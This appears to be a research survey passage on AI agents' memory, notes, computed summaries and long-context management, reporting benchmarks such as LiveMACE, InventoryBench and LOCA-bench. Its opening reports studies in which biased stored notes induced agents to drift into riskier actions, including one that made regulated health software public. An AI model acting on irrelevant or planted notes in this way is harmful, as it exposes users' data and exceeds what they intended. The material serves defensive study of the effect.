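These are worst-case figures, because a language model rewrote the scenarios over four rounds to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible, and the notes often shared words with the tool's settings. When Dabas and colleagues gave each scenario biased notes written for a different one, 85 per cent of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41 per cent for GPT-5.4. Software that manages an agent's notes can worsen the effect by leaving out the circumstances in which a preference applied, so that a habit of skimming novels is recorded as a general preference for speed.

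An automated scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 608 as having settings that could be affected. In tests on copies that could not carry out real actions, the researchers induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 others. In one case, a note about a relaxed attitude to risk led the model to make a project containing regulated health software public instead of private.

The agent has to judge whether the note applies to the task. Checking the note against its source would not help, because the user really does skim novels. An instruction to ignore irrelevant notes reduced GPT-5.4's degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its neutral rate of 0.07. A separate filtering model removed every biased note from MemDrift, but on a harder set, where personal details sometimes mattered, it kept only 61.0 per cent of the relevant notes and let through 10.3 per cent of the irrelevant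 ones.

### A month of trading with and without notes

It is harder to tell whether notes helped in trading, where nobody knows the right action in advance, than in MERIT and MemDrift, whose designers know it and can score each action. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in live markets with simulated money from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Each model managed one $10,000 account with stored notes and one without, and made decisions every four hours on 6 cryptocurrencies and 17 US stocks. Both accounts had the same market tools. The agents without notes could also look up their recent decisions, so the comparison measures the value of selected lessons, not of all knowledge of the past.

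A note in this system links a market condition to what happened next and to a rule for similar situations. The agent chooses when to save notes and search for them. Three language models scored the notes for *content quality* (whether they were general, informative and not repetitive) and separately scored *usage quality* (whether the agent searched at a sensible time and then used what it found in its reasoning or trades). Both scores run from 0 to 1, and returns are in per cent.

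| Model | Notes stored | Content quality | Usage quality | Return with notes | Return without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0.978 | 0.762 | +1.99 | +3.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41 | 0.938 | 0.680 | +1.78 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | 0.938 | 0.497 | +2.14 | +3.46 |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 | 0.760 | 0.855 | +0.84 | −2.07 |
| Qwen3-Max | 11 | 0.878 | 0.742 | +0.33 | +6.83 |

Gemini stored the most notes but used them worst. Grok had the lowest content score but the highest usage score. GPT-5.4 searched its notes 332 times but saved only one, a warning against buying Bitcoin or Ether near a recent high after a strong rise. The "recent high" moves with the price, so the rule kept seeming relevant, and the model usually concluded that it had nothing new to save.

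Neither score measures whether a rule was good advice for the current market. Qwen's notes favoured holding existing positions and taking profits after sharp rises. On 8 and 9 May, the account with notes followed this advice and missed a rally in the cryptocurrency Solana, while the account without notes bought in and gained. A rule can therefore become stale like a price can, but with no single record that would show it. The search also gave age little weight. It ranked notes by

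0.8 × similarity + 0.2 × 0.5^(d/7)

where d is the note's age in days, so even a brand-new note could gain at most 0.2 over a very old one.

All five accounts with notes lost less in their worst periods than those without, and four of the five had a smaller maximum fall from a previous high. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as better control of risk. Holding more cash would have the same effect, and in one episode DeepSeek's notes led it to keep $9,330 of its roughly $10,000 in cash. Returns were higher with notes for two models and lower for three, averaging 1.4 per cent with notes and 2.3 per cent without. With one month and one account per condition, these differences could easily be due to chance.

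### When to look again

Checking every fact before every action would be slow and expensive, and a check is useful only if it could change what the agent does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, turn this principle into a calculation. Let p be the probability that a note is wrong, θ the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, κ the loss from not acting, and c the cost of a check. If the check is always right and θ is greater than κ, the expected losses are:

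- acting without checking: pθ
- not acting: κ
- checking, and acting only if the note is right: c + pκ

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the $6 umbrella price is out of date, that going without umbrellas would cost the shop $20, and that a lookup costs $1 in fees and delay. If the price has risen to $9, the shop overpays by $75. Ordering without checking then has an expected loss of $7.50, compared with $3 for checking first, so the lookup is worth making. If the price could have risen by only 40 cents, the shop would overpay by at most $10, which is still better than losing $20 by going without. The lookup could not change the decision, so it would not be worth making.

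Real checks can be wrong too. If a check is right with probability r, the chance that the note is wrong even after the check confirms it is

p(1 − r) / [(1 − p)r + p(1 − r)]

With r = 0.9, this is about 1.2 per cent for the umbrella price. The shop's agent should act without checking if a mistake would cost less than about $51, and check if it would cost between $51 and $1,540. Above that, even a confirmed price would be too risky to act on, so the agent should decline without paying for the check. If checks are too expensive, there is no range in which the agent should check.

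Wang and colleagues built a program that makes this calculation before an agent acts, and tested it on simulated tasks with hidden changes to the facts. The harmful-action rate was 66.67 per cent when the agent never checked, 23.67 per cent when it made every available check, and zero when the program chose the checks. The program's checks used 1.219 units per action, compared with 1.976 for checking everything, and the program allowed every safe action. The harm rate over the whole task was still 7.03 per cent. The program was told how many units each check would use and how reliable it was, which a real agent may not know, and the tests contained far more wrong facts than ordinary work would.

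Models cannot yet be relied on to judge whether an earlier tool result is still current. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they often fail to account for elapsed time when deciding whether to call a tool again. They sometimes reuse a result that is probably out of date, and sometimes repeat a call whose result is still good. A harness can help by timestamping every note and tool result and requiring a fresh lookup before any expensive or irreversible action that depends on a fact that can change.

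Telling the model to verify conflicting results with further tool calls partly protects it from tool errors. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this instruction reduced the use of wrong results from 40.2 to 30.4 per cent for code and from 75.4 to 70.0 per cent for search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Telling the model to compare results with its own knowledge reduced the use of wrong search results further, to 67.6 per cent, but lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2 to 90.9 per cent.

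Calling the same source again may only repeat the error. In the LiveMACE trial, Gemini placed a trade and then read its account, which still showed the old positions because the account data lagged behind the trades. It assumed the order was delayed and placed it again several times. Reading the account again straight away could have returned the same old positions, but the confirmation already in the agent's context showed that the first trade had gone through. Zhao and colleagues fixed the fault and excluded the run from their results.

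## Repeated decisions with and without computed summaries and recommendations

An agent that makes the same kind of decision many times builds up a record of its choices and their results. A prompt-only agent has to read and interpret that record before each new choice. The harness can do part of this work by including averages or a suggested decision in the prompt. The agent then benefits from outside calculation without calling a tool.

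### Choosing among options with unknown rewards

The simplest task of this kind is the *multi-armed bandit*. The name refers to a casino slot machine with several arms, each with its own payout, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. In each round, the agent pulls one arm and sees the reward from that arm only. It can *exploit* the arm that has paid best so far, or *explore* one it knows less about, which may cost reward now but reveal something better. The usual measure of failure is *regret*:

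regret = Σₜ [μ* − μ(aₜ)]

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(aₜ) is that of the arm chosen in round t. With a good strategy, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the shop's website shows each visitor one of three umbrella adverts. The reward is 1 if the visitor buys and 0 otherwise. The record of the first ten visitors reads A1, B0, C0, A1, A0, B1, A1, B0, A0, C1, which reduces to this table:

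| Advert | Times shown | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.60 |
| B | 3 | 0.33 |
| C | 2 | 0.50 |

These six numbers can replace the full record, however many visitors there are. If an advert has a fixed probability p of making a sale, any particular sequence of n results with s sales has probability pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The order of the results does not appear in this formula, so it gives no evidence about p. Statisticians call a summary a *sufficient statistic* if it keeps everything in the data that bears on the unknown quantities. The counts and averages are sufficient only while p stays fixed. If customers are getting tired of advert A, the order of its results matters, and the average hides the decline.

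A standard algorithm called UCB, for upper confidence bound, needs nothing beyond these numbers. It picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward + α√(ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the agent has chosen that arm, and α sets how much to explore. With α = 1, the scores after ten visitors are 1.28 for A, 1.21 for B and 1.57 for C. UCB therefore shows C next, because two trials leave the most doubt about it. A *greedy* rule, which always picks the highest average, would show A and might never find out that C is better.

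### Summaries for the models of 2024

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave bandit problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* In the main problem, one of five buttons gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the other four did so 40 per cent of the time. The models usually played 100 rounds and had no tools. The researchers varied the prompt in five ways, including whether it hinted at the need to explore, allowed chain of thought, or replaced the raw record of past rounds with a table of counts and averages.

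The only tested configuration that explored well combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, chain of thought and the computed summary. It earned about as much as a standard bandit algorithm. The same prompt failed when it gave the raw record instead of the summary. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early in more than 60 per cent of runs and never returned to it. In some other configurations, the model chose all the buttons about equally often and never settled on the best one.

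The raw record contains all the information in the summary, so the summary helped by organising the data and doing the arithmetic. However, the search for working prompts was far from exhaustive. GPT-4 was slow and expensive, and the main tests covered only about ten of its possible configurations, with ten runs each.

In one condition of *EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024), the harness calculated both parts of the UCB score for every arm, so the model only had to add the two numbers for each arm and pick the arm with the largest total. The table gives win rates over 16 bandit tasks. A win means earning significantly more reward than another of the 32 combinations of model and method in the study.

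| What the prompt contained | Gemma 9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw record | 10.5% | 27.7% | 45.5% |
| Counts and averages | 5.3% | 34.8% | 60.0% |
| Both parts of the UCB score | 4.1% | 32.2% | 59.6% |

The UCB algorithm on its own had a win rate of 90.6 per cent. The summary helped the two larger models and seems to have hurt the small one. Adding the ready-made scores to the summary brought no improvement. In a problem that suits the algorithm this well, a designer who has already computed the scores would do better to let the algorithm choose.

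Training also improved the model's choices. After Nie and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on records of UCB's decisions, it reached 65.6 per cent when given the raw record, more than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro reached with any prompt in the table.

Simple summaries stop working in a *contextual bandit*, where the reward also depends on a situation that changes every round. In a film recommendation task, for example, a film's average rating is a poor guide to whether a particular user will like it. A separate average for every user and film wouldn't help much either, because each would be based on very few ratings. The harness can still fit a statistical model to the record and print its estimates. In the film task, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's win rate from 7.1 to 64.3 per cent, compared with 96.4 per cent for the matching algorithm.

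### What newer models still get wrong

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. To test exploitation, they gave each model a raw bandit record and asked which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the record grew. GPT-5 mini was right every time, so a computed table would not have helped it with this step.

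Contextual problems were harder. In a small one with numerical data, a Python interpreter raised GPT-4's accuracy above that of GPT-5.2 without tools. It also raised the experiment's cost from a few dollars to about $70 and its running time from under five minutes to more than six hours. In a second problem, with situations described in words and nonlinear rewards, GPT-4o with the interpreter did worst of all set-ups tested. A simple linear regression was right about 70 per cent of the time and beat every model. Harris and Slivkins suggest that the model has to choose a method as well as carry it out, and that an interpreter helps only with carrying it out. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to testing tool calling in repeated decisions, but the models that had the interpreter are now old.

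They also tried shortening the record, for instance by keeping only the past situations most similar to the current one. With two arms and two numbers describing each situation, this let GPT-4 draw on 4,000 rounds, far too many for its context window, and choose correctly 80 to 90 per cent of the time. With five arms and five numbers, GPT-4o chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time using the best kind of summary, well below linear regression.

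Language models have improved more at interpreting evidence than at choosing what evidence to collect. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured the two skills separately with a four-button game. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. A perfect player would succeed in 67.8 per cent of games, and the human volunteers succeeded in about 61 per cent. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the accuracy lost to misjudging the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the accuracy lost to badly chosen presses by only 3.0. Every model lost more accuracy to badly chosen presses than the volunteers did.

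Models often commit to an option too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models chose between two partners for 50 rounds, and in many runs they settled on one within the first few rounds, sometimes the worse one. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in search tasks where poor solutions near the start looked promising. With 36 queries to find the highest value hidden in a branching tree, GPT-5 reached 58 per cent of the maximum, while a program of a few lines reached 94 per cent. Periodically replacing the history with a summary improved the models' results.

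A computed summary had a much smaller effect in *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), which simulated a laboratory searching 160,000 protein variants for a good one. The agent had 60 measurements, each with random error, and could use each to test a new variant or re-test an old one. It had no tools and saw its full record in every prompt. On an artificial set of variants, a simple scripted rule used 24 per cent of its measurements for re-tests, while Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used 75 to 94 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14 per cent and often chose its final variant based on a single measurement that was high by chance. All five models tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol, ended with a worse variant than the rule did.

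Karim and Keon then gave the three models that re-tested heavily a ledger with the number of readings, the mean and the standard error for each variant. The ledger changed their share of re-tests by at most five percentage points. A list of untried variants reduced re-testing in all three models, and on real protein data it closed most of the gap between the final picks of two of them and those of the scripted rule. These models could already keep track of their results but had trouble coming up with new variants to test, which a summary of past results cannot supply.

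The experimenters had scrambled the names of the protein building blocks to prevent recall, which may have made it harder for models to propose new candidates. Models suggest options well when the names are informative. Harris and Slivkins asked small models to propose ten films for a user, then ran a bandit algorithm on the list. Mistral 7B's suggestions earned about 735 points over 1,000 rounds, compared with 570 for ten random films.

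But names can also mislead a model. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), Qwen3-32B had almost no regret in three-armed problems when the arms' names were helpful, but its normalised regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90 when they were misleading. A model given a table of averages would still see those names.

The source of a summary also matters. *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making* (Yang, Leitner and Burke, 2025) tested two small models on steering a marker across a grid to a goal. On an open 16 by 16 grid, Llama 3.1 8B reached the goal in 98 per cent of attempts with a basic prompt, but in none when it also had to summarise its own strategy and reuse the summary. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's success rate fell from 100 to 87 per cent. Both models are very weak by current standards, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's own summary as equivalent to one computed by a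 program.

### Calculating an order

Pulling an arm in a bandit doesn't change the arms, whereas each stock order affects the next. Baek and colleagues use a standard formula for the target level of stock:

target = (1 + L)m + z√(1 + L)s

Here m is the average demand per period, s is the standard deviation of demand per period (how much it varies), and L is the delivery delay in periods. The number z sets the safety margin and depends on the *service level*, the share of the time that stock should be enough to meet demand.

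Suppose the shop sells 50 umbrellas a week on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and deliveries take one week. The stock must cover two weeks, so expected demand is 100. The two weeks' variances add up to 10² + 10² = 200, so the standard deviation is √200, or about 14.1. For a 90 per cent service level, z is 1.28. The target is 100 + 1.28 × 14.1, or about 118 umbrellas. If 55 are on the shelf and 20 are on their way, the shop should order 43.

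The best service level is p/(p + h), where p is the profit on a sale and h is the cost of keeping an unsold unit for one period. A profit of $9 and a holding cost of $1 give a service level of 90 per cent. The formula also caps each order at m + 1.64s, here about 66 umbrellas, to avoid sudden large deliveries.

An agent working unaided can make several mistakes. It might double the standard deviation instead of multiplying it by √2, which gives a target of 126, or forget the umbrellas already on their way and order 63.

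A different weakness of the formula is that its mean and standard deviation become misleading when demand shifts. They are a sufficient summary of past demand if it is steady and follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Suppose weekly demand doubles to 100 after 20 weeks. Five weeks later, the average over the whole record is only 60 and the standard deviation has risen to about 22, because the record mixes two levels of demand. The formula then gives a target of about 160 when the shop needs about 218. The cap on each order, now about 97, is less than one week's sales.

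### Four ways to combine a model and a formula

InventoryBench, a benchmark Baek and colleagues released in February 2026, tests whether a model and a formula can make up for each other's weaknesses. Of its 1,320 instances, 720 use artificial demand over 50 periods and 600 use a year of weekly H&M clothing sales. Each instance starts with no stock and five past demand figures. The costs imply a service level of 50, 80 or 95 per cent. Orders arrive immediately, after four periods, or after a random delay of one to three periods. When the delay is random, one order in four never arrives.

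The score is the agent's profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand with nothing left over. A loss counts as zero. The table gives the scores of Gemini 3 Flash. The columns for fixed delays give average scores on the artificial instances only, and the other two columns cover both kinds of instances.

| Arrangement | All instances | No delay | Four-period delay | Random delay, lost orders |
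|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.818 | 0.536 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.825 | 0.434 | 0.353 |
| Model feeds formula | 0.501 | 0.860 | 0.558 | 0.218 |
| Formula advises model | 0.538 | 0.839 | 0.539 | 0.385 |

A model can either estimate demand and delay for the formula to use, or receive the formula's advice and choose whether to override it. The second arrangement had the best overall score, 21 per cent higher than the formula alone.

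The harness computed the advice and placed it in the prompt. The model answered once per period, without the overhead of deciding whether to request a calculation and writing the request. The study therefore shows the value of outside calculation but does not test how well a model calls tools. It also does not isolate the effect of the recommended number, because the advised model's prompt included the demand statistics, an explanation of the formula and a list of the formula's weaknesses, such as its inability to detect lost orders.

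Advice also helps only if the model uses it. GPT-5 mini scored 0.461 with the formula's advice and 0.460 without it. Baek and colleagues suggest that the model tended to ignore the advice.

#### Delivery delays

With fixed delays, the best arrangement used the formula for the final calculation. The model alone did especially badly when deliveries took four periods, since it had to plan for five periods of demand and keep track of several orders. With steady demand and a 50 per cent service level, the model scored 0.015 and the formula scored 0.519.

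The ranking reversed when orders were lost, because the formula still counted them as stock in transit. In one instance, it recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units of a strap top as in transit. Gemini identified several deliveries as long overdue, estimated the true figure at 390 and ordered 210.

The model alone also responded too little to costs. With no delay, an ideal policy would have stock left over in 50 per cent of periods at a 50 per cent service level and in 95 per cent at a 95 per cent level. Delays make an exact match impossible, but the share should still rise clearly with the service level. It rose only from 73.6 to 76.4 per cent for the model alone, compared with 47.0 to 59.7 per cent for the formula. The advised model was in between, rising from 67.2 to 74.1 per cent.

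#### Changes in demand

The next table leaves out the instances with random delays, so that the differences mostly reflect how well each arrangement handled demand.

| Demand | Formula alone | Model alone | Model feeds formula | Formula advises model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.780 | 0.771 |
| Sudden rise | 0.774 | 0.703 | 0.800 | 0.789 |
| Sudden fall | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.656 | 0.611 |
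| Upward trend | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.791 | 0.761 |
| Downward trend | 0.521 | 0.597 | 0.657 | 0.600 |
| Regular cycles | 0.676 | 0.585 | 0.661 | 0.644 |
| H&M sales | 0.486 | 0.488 | 0.537 | 0.525 |

The model helped most when demand moved in one direction. In one instance, average demand doubled from 100 to 200 in period 16. Gemini flagged the first high figure as a possible change and, after a second, planned for about 220. A more complex formula could also detect such shifts, but Baek and colleagues note that no single standard method handles all the patterns in the benchmark.

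The same tendency to infer change did harm when demand was steady. In one instance, demand varied randomly around a constant average of 100. After a single period of 145, Gemini reported that demand had shifted to a higher level and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63, and Gemini then reported a downward trend.

The gains on H&M sales come partly from the product description and the date, which the model receives and the formula ignores. For a swimwear item, the model predicted higher demand in March and low demand in November. Recalled knowledge is useful here because it concerns the seasons and doesn't require remembering the sales figures.

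#### Adding a person

Baek and colleagues also asked 69 volunteers to play three instances. People who saw only the formula's recommendation scored 0.466 on average. Those who also saw the model's recommendation and reasoning before setting the order themselves scored 0.534. The advised model working alone scored 0.482 on the same instances. When the model placed the orders and people could only give it written guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464. In the later periods of the instance with lost orders, people ordered more than the model recommended, because the model sometimes followed the formula without accounting for deliveries that had failed to arrive.

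## Errors that come from long contexts

A stock lookup can save the shop's agent from reading months of sales, because the result is a single number. Most tools return much more. A search can return pages of text and a database query hundreds of rows, and a simple harness keeps all of it in the context until the task ends. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) notes that over many calls, these results can make up most of the context. An agent that calls tools to avoid reading a long history can therefore end up with more to read than the history itself.

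### How fast the context grows

Suppose each call adds q tokens of reasoning and request and r tokens of result. After n calls, the context contains

C₀ + n(q + r)

tokens, where C₀ is the length of the instructions and tool definitions. An agent that makes 50 calls, each returning 2,000 tokens, collects 100,000 tokens of results, about as much text as a novel. If q is 200, the requests and reasoning add another 10,000.

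The model processes far more than 110,000 tokens in total, because the harness resends the whole context after each call. Leaving out C₀, the model reads 2,200 tokens after the first call, 4,400 after the second and 110,000 after the last, for a total of 2,200 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,805,000. Doubling the number of calls doubles the final context but roughly quadruples the total number of tokens processed. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, *Folio* (Ruan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives this price as a thirtieth of the normal rate. The discount doesn't make it easier for the model to find information in the text.

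### Fitting the text in and using it

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) distinguishes a model's hard limit on context length from its *effective* context window, the length beyond which the quality of its reasoning drops too far. The effective window is often much smaller. Some current models accept a million tokens, so 110,000 would fit easily within the hard limit but could still exceed the effective window.

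Suppose the context holds 50 daily stock readings, and the latest is 55. The model may pick out an older reading of 75, which is an error in finding the right item. Or it may find the 55 but write 65 in its calculation, which is an error in using the item. A larger context window only keeps the harness from having to drop the latest reading or an instruction for lack of space, and doesn't prevent either error.

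### LOCA-bench: the same task in larger surroundings

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests how well agents do a fixed task as the amount of material around it grows. In one task, the agent collects exam details from a university's course website and email, then enters them in a spreadsheet. A program generates the courses, announcements and messages from templates, so the experimenters can add more without changing the instructions. They can also add irrelevant messages and awkward cases, such as courses with no exam.

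A script measures the size of the environment by making the tool calls needed to read all the relevant material and counting the tokens that come back. The benchmark has 15 tasks, with five versions of each task at each of seven sizes from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, which makes 75 test cases per size. Another program checks the final state of the spreadsheet, calendar or shop system, and the agent gets no credit for partial success. The table shows the percentage of cases solved by agents running in a plain ReAct loop.

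| Size | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiniMax-M2.1 | GLM-4.7 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 96.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 78.7 | 69.3 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| 16K | 84.0 | 70.7 | 57.3 | 80.0 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 56.0 |
| 32K | 84.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 61.3 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 38.7 |
| 64K | 65.3 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 25.3 |
| 96K | 45.3 | 44.0 | 32.0 | 16.0 | 22.7 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
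| 128K | 34.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 | 20.0 | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| 256K | 14.7 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 72 of 75 cases at the smallest size and 11 at the largest. Some of that fall came from running out of space in its 200,000-token context window. When a run exceeded the window, the harness dropped the oldest text and the agent had to fetch it again. Gemini 3 Flash also declined, but without running out of space. Its success rate at the 128K size was a third of its rate at 8K, although its runs at 128K averaged only 101,000 tokens and its window held more than a million.

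Those 101,000 tokens also suggest that Gemini left some material unread. Beyond the 96K size, most models stopped making more calls even though there was more to find, and models that retrieved more tended to do better. In one run, an agent looking for certain products fetched the first 100, found no matches and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Other agents read the right material but misused it. One found a machine's correct vibration reading, 1.61, but later recorded it as 2.46. Another changed the column names in a file despite an explicit instruction to keep them.

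The table doesn't isolate the effect of context length, because larger environments also require more work. For example, a schedule with more exams has more entries to get right. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success depended more on the number of steps than on context length.

Newer models have scored much higher. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, ran all 525 cases with the full history in the context and a limit of 100 tool calls. Kimi-K3 solved 69.7 per cent, compared with an average of 31.2 per cent for Kimi K2 in the table above. GLM-5.3 solved 62.9 per cent, compared with 35.2 per cent for GLM-4.7. The two harnesses differ, which may account for some of the gain.

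### AgentLongBench: many short rounds or a few long ones

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models read logs of an agent's work. The logs run from 32,000 to 4 million tokens and record a game in which a player tries to identify a hidden Pokémon. In each round, the player asks a tool for Pokémon with certain attributes, makes a guess and learns which attributes of the guess were right. A program generates the game, and the tested models only read the log and answer questions about it.

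The logs come in two formats of about the same total length. In the first, the tool returns only the Pokémon that match every requested attribute, so it takes hundreds of short rounds to reach that length. In the second, the tool returns a full list for each attribute, so the log has fewer but much longer rounds. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy on logs of 128,000 tokens. The third column estimates how much text the model has to go through to collect the evidence for one answer.

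| Format | Question about | Tokens to go through | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many short rounds | The game's feedback | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Many short rounds | The tool's results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Few long rounds | The game's feedback | 536 | 68.2% |
| Few long rounds | The tool's results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy ranged from 25.3 to 68.2 per cent at the same total length, so length alone doesn't explain the errors. GPT-4.1 had trouble tracking the game's state over hundreds of rounds, and even more trouble extracting exact entries from dense lists. The more text an answer required, the lower the accuracy. However, this pattern rests on four averages, and the questions about tool results may also be harder for other reasons.

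Questions about the game's feedback were harder in the format with short answers, but the experimenters had to add rounds to make the logs equally long. In a real task, a tool that returns only the matching items would leave a much shorter log, so the result doesn't necessarily count against such tools.

Fang and colleagues also masked all the names and attributes by replacing them with codes such as "Item_84". One question asks the model to identify the hidden Pokémon by combining every clue. With real names, GPT-4.1 was right about 30 to 40 per cent of the time on the shorter logs. With codes, almost every model scored close to zero. The log contained everything needed in both cases, so the models had probably been using recalled facts about Pokémon as a shortcut. Part of the gap may also be because codes are harder to read than names.

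### Clearing old tool results

Zeng and colleagues tried several remedies on LOCA-bench at the 128K size. The table gives the percentage of cases solved.

| Remedy | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Clearing old tool calls and results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Clearing old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Summarising the history | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
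| Telling the model how much space is left | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Letting the model save notes | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Filtering results in code | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

One case is worth 1.3 points, so each model solved one or two more cases when old tool results were cleared, a difference that could be due to chance. Clearing could rarely have helped Gemini and GPT-5.2, because the harness started clearing only at 200,000 tokens and their runs without any remedy averaged 101,000 and 141,000.

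Clearing old tool results helped more when it began earlier. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained two versions of a web-search model with 9 billion weights. In one, the harness replaced all but the five latest tool results with a marker but kept all the model's reasoning. In the other, it kept everything. Clearing reduced the text in the context by 79.1 per cent and raised accuracy on three sets of search questions from 49.6 to 59.8 per cent, from 30.0 to 35.9 per cent and from 31.6 to 38.5 per cent.

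The model could do without the old results because its reasoning usually repeated the important parts. Nong and colleagues found 55 runs in which a cleared result had contained evidence for the answer. In 44 of them, the model had already recorded that evidence in its reasoning. The other 11 all had more than 40 calls, and among runs of that length the model had recorded the evidence in only 21 of 32. The 50-call example would fall in this group.

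Old tool results can also cause errors if they stay in the context. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) describes an agent that fills in expense forms, where early tool results show the form as it was before later changes. The agent did better with its last five calls than with the full history. Similarly, only the latest of the shop's 50 stock readings is still true. But an old result that records a supplier's minimum order may matter as much on the last day as on the first, and a rule that deletes results by age would remove it.

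### Summarising the history

A summary can keep an old fact and drop the text around it. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested summaries in AppWorld, a simulation in which agents operate everyday apps. Whenever the context exceeded about 4,000 tokens, a model summarized the history, and later summaries built on earlier ones. Each agent attempted 168 tasks twice. The table shows the average success rate and, in brackets, the share of tasks solved both times.

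| History | MiniMax-M3 | Kimi-K2.7-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.7 (77.4) | 82.7 (73.8) |
| Oldest text dropped | 63.7 (53.0) | 58.3 (47.0) |
| Summary with a standard prompt | 71.4 (59.5) | 46.1 (33.3) |
| Summary with an improved prompt | 77.1 (67.3) | 84.5 (79.2) |

With the standard prompt, summarising lowered MiniMax-M3's score by 14 points and Kimi's by 37. Lost facts can't fully explain this, because an AppWorld agent can look most things up again. To find other causes, Min and colleagues saved the state of the apps at 590 moments when the harness was about to summarise. They let MiniMax-M3 continue from each one, sometimes with the full recent history and sometimes with the summary. With the summary, its first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to produce an error. From the second action on, it also repeated more of its earlier calls.

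The agent also had trouble recognising that it had finished. With a very tight limit of 2,000 tokens, it ended the task at the last step 44.6 per cent of the time when it had a summary, 66.6 per cent when it had the full history, and 77.2 per cent when it had only the most recent text. A summary may record that the agent placed an order without making clear whether that was the last step.

Min and colleagues used these errors to improve the prompt that tells the model how to summarise:

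1. They chose 12 points where summarising had led to errors and had the model write three summaries for each.
2. They let the agent continue from each summary and counted its failed and repeated actions.
3. They showed a model the best and worst summary from each point and had it write five new versions of the prompt.
4. They kept the version with which the agent solved the most practice tasks twice in a row.

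They developed the prompt with MiniMax-M3, where it recovered about 40 per cent of the loss. It worked even better for Kimi, which scored slightly higher than with its complete history, though the difference was about six of 336 attempts. So the effect of summarising depends heavily on the prompt. The 4,000-token limit was also far tighter than most agents need. *ContextRender* (2026) selects history by how later steps depend on earlier ones. With a history budget of 6,000 tokens, it kept performance close to or above that of full history and cut costs by 10.2 to 32.2 per cent.

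### Saving notes and keeping the originals

An agent can also take notes during a task and reread them later. On LOCA-bench, a note-taking tool raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 5.3 points and Gemini's by 9.4, but lowered DeepSeek's by 2.7. In AgentLongBench, Fang and colleagues tested four memory systems with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which did better without them at most context lengths. Identifying the benchmark's hidden Pokémon requires every clue, so a memory system that loses one can make the answer impossible to find.

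Like summaries, notes require the model to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. Ruan and colleagues avoid this by storing every original result outside the context under a short label. When their system, Folio, shortens the context, it leaves an outline with one line per call, such as "t3.12, export_table, 900 rows". The agent can later use the label to read part of the table or run a program on all of it. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which the agent chooses which results to replace with a note.

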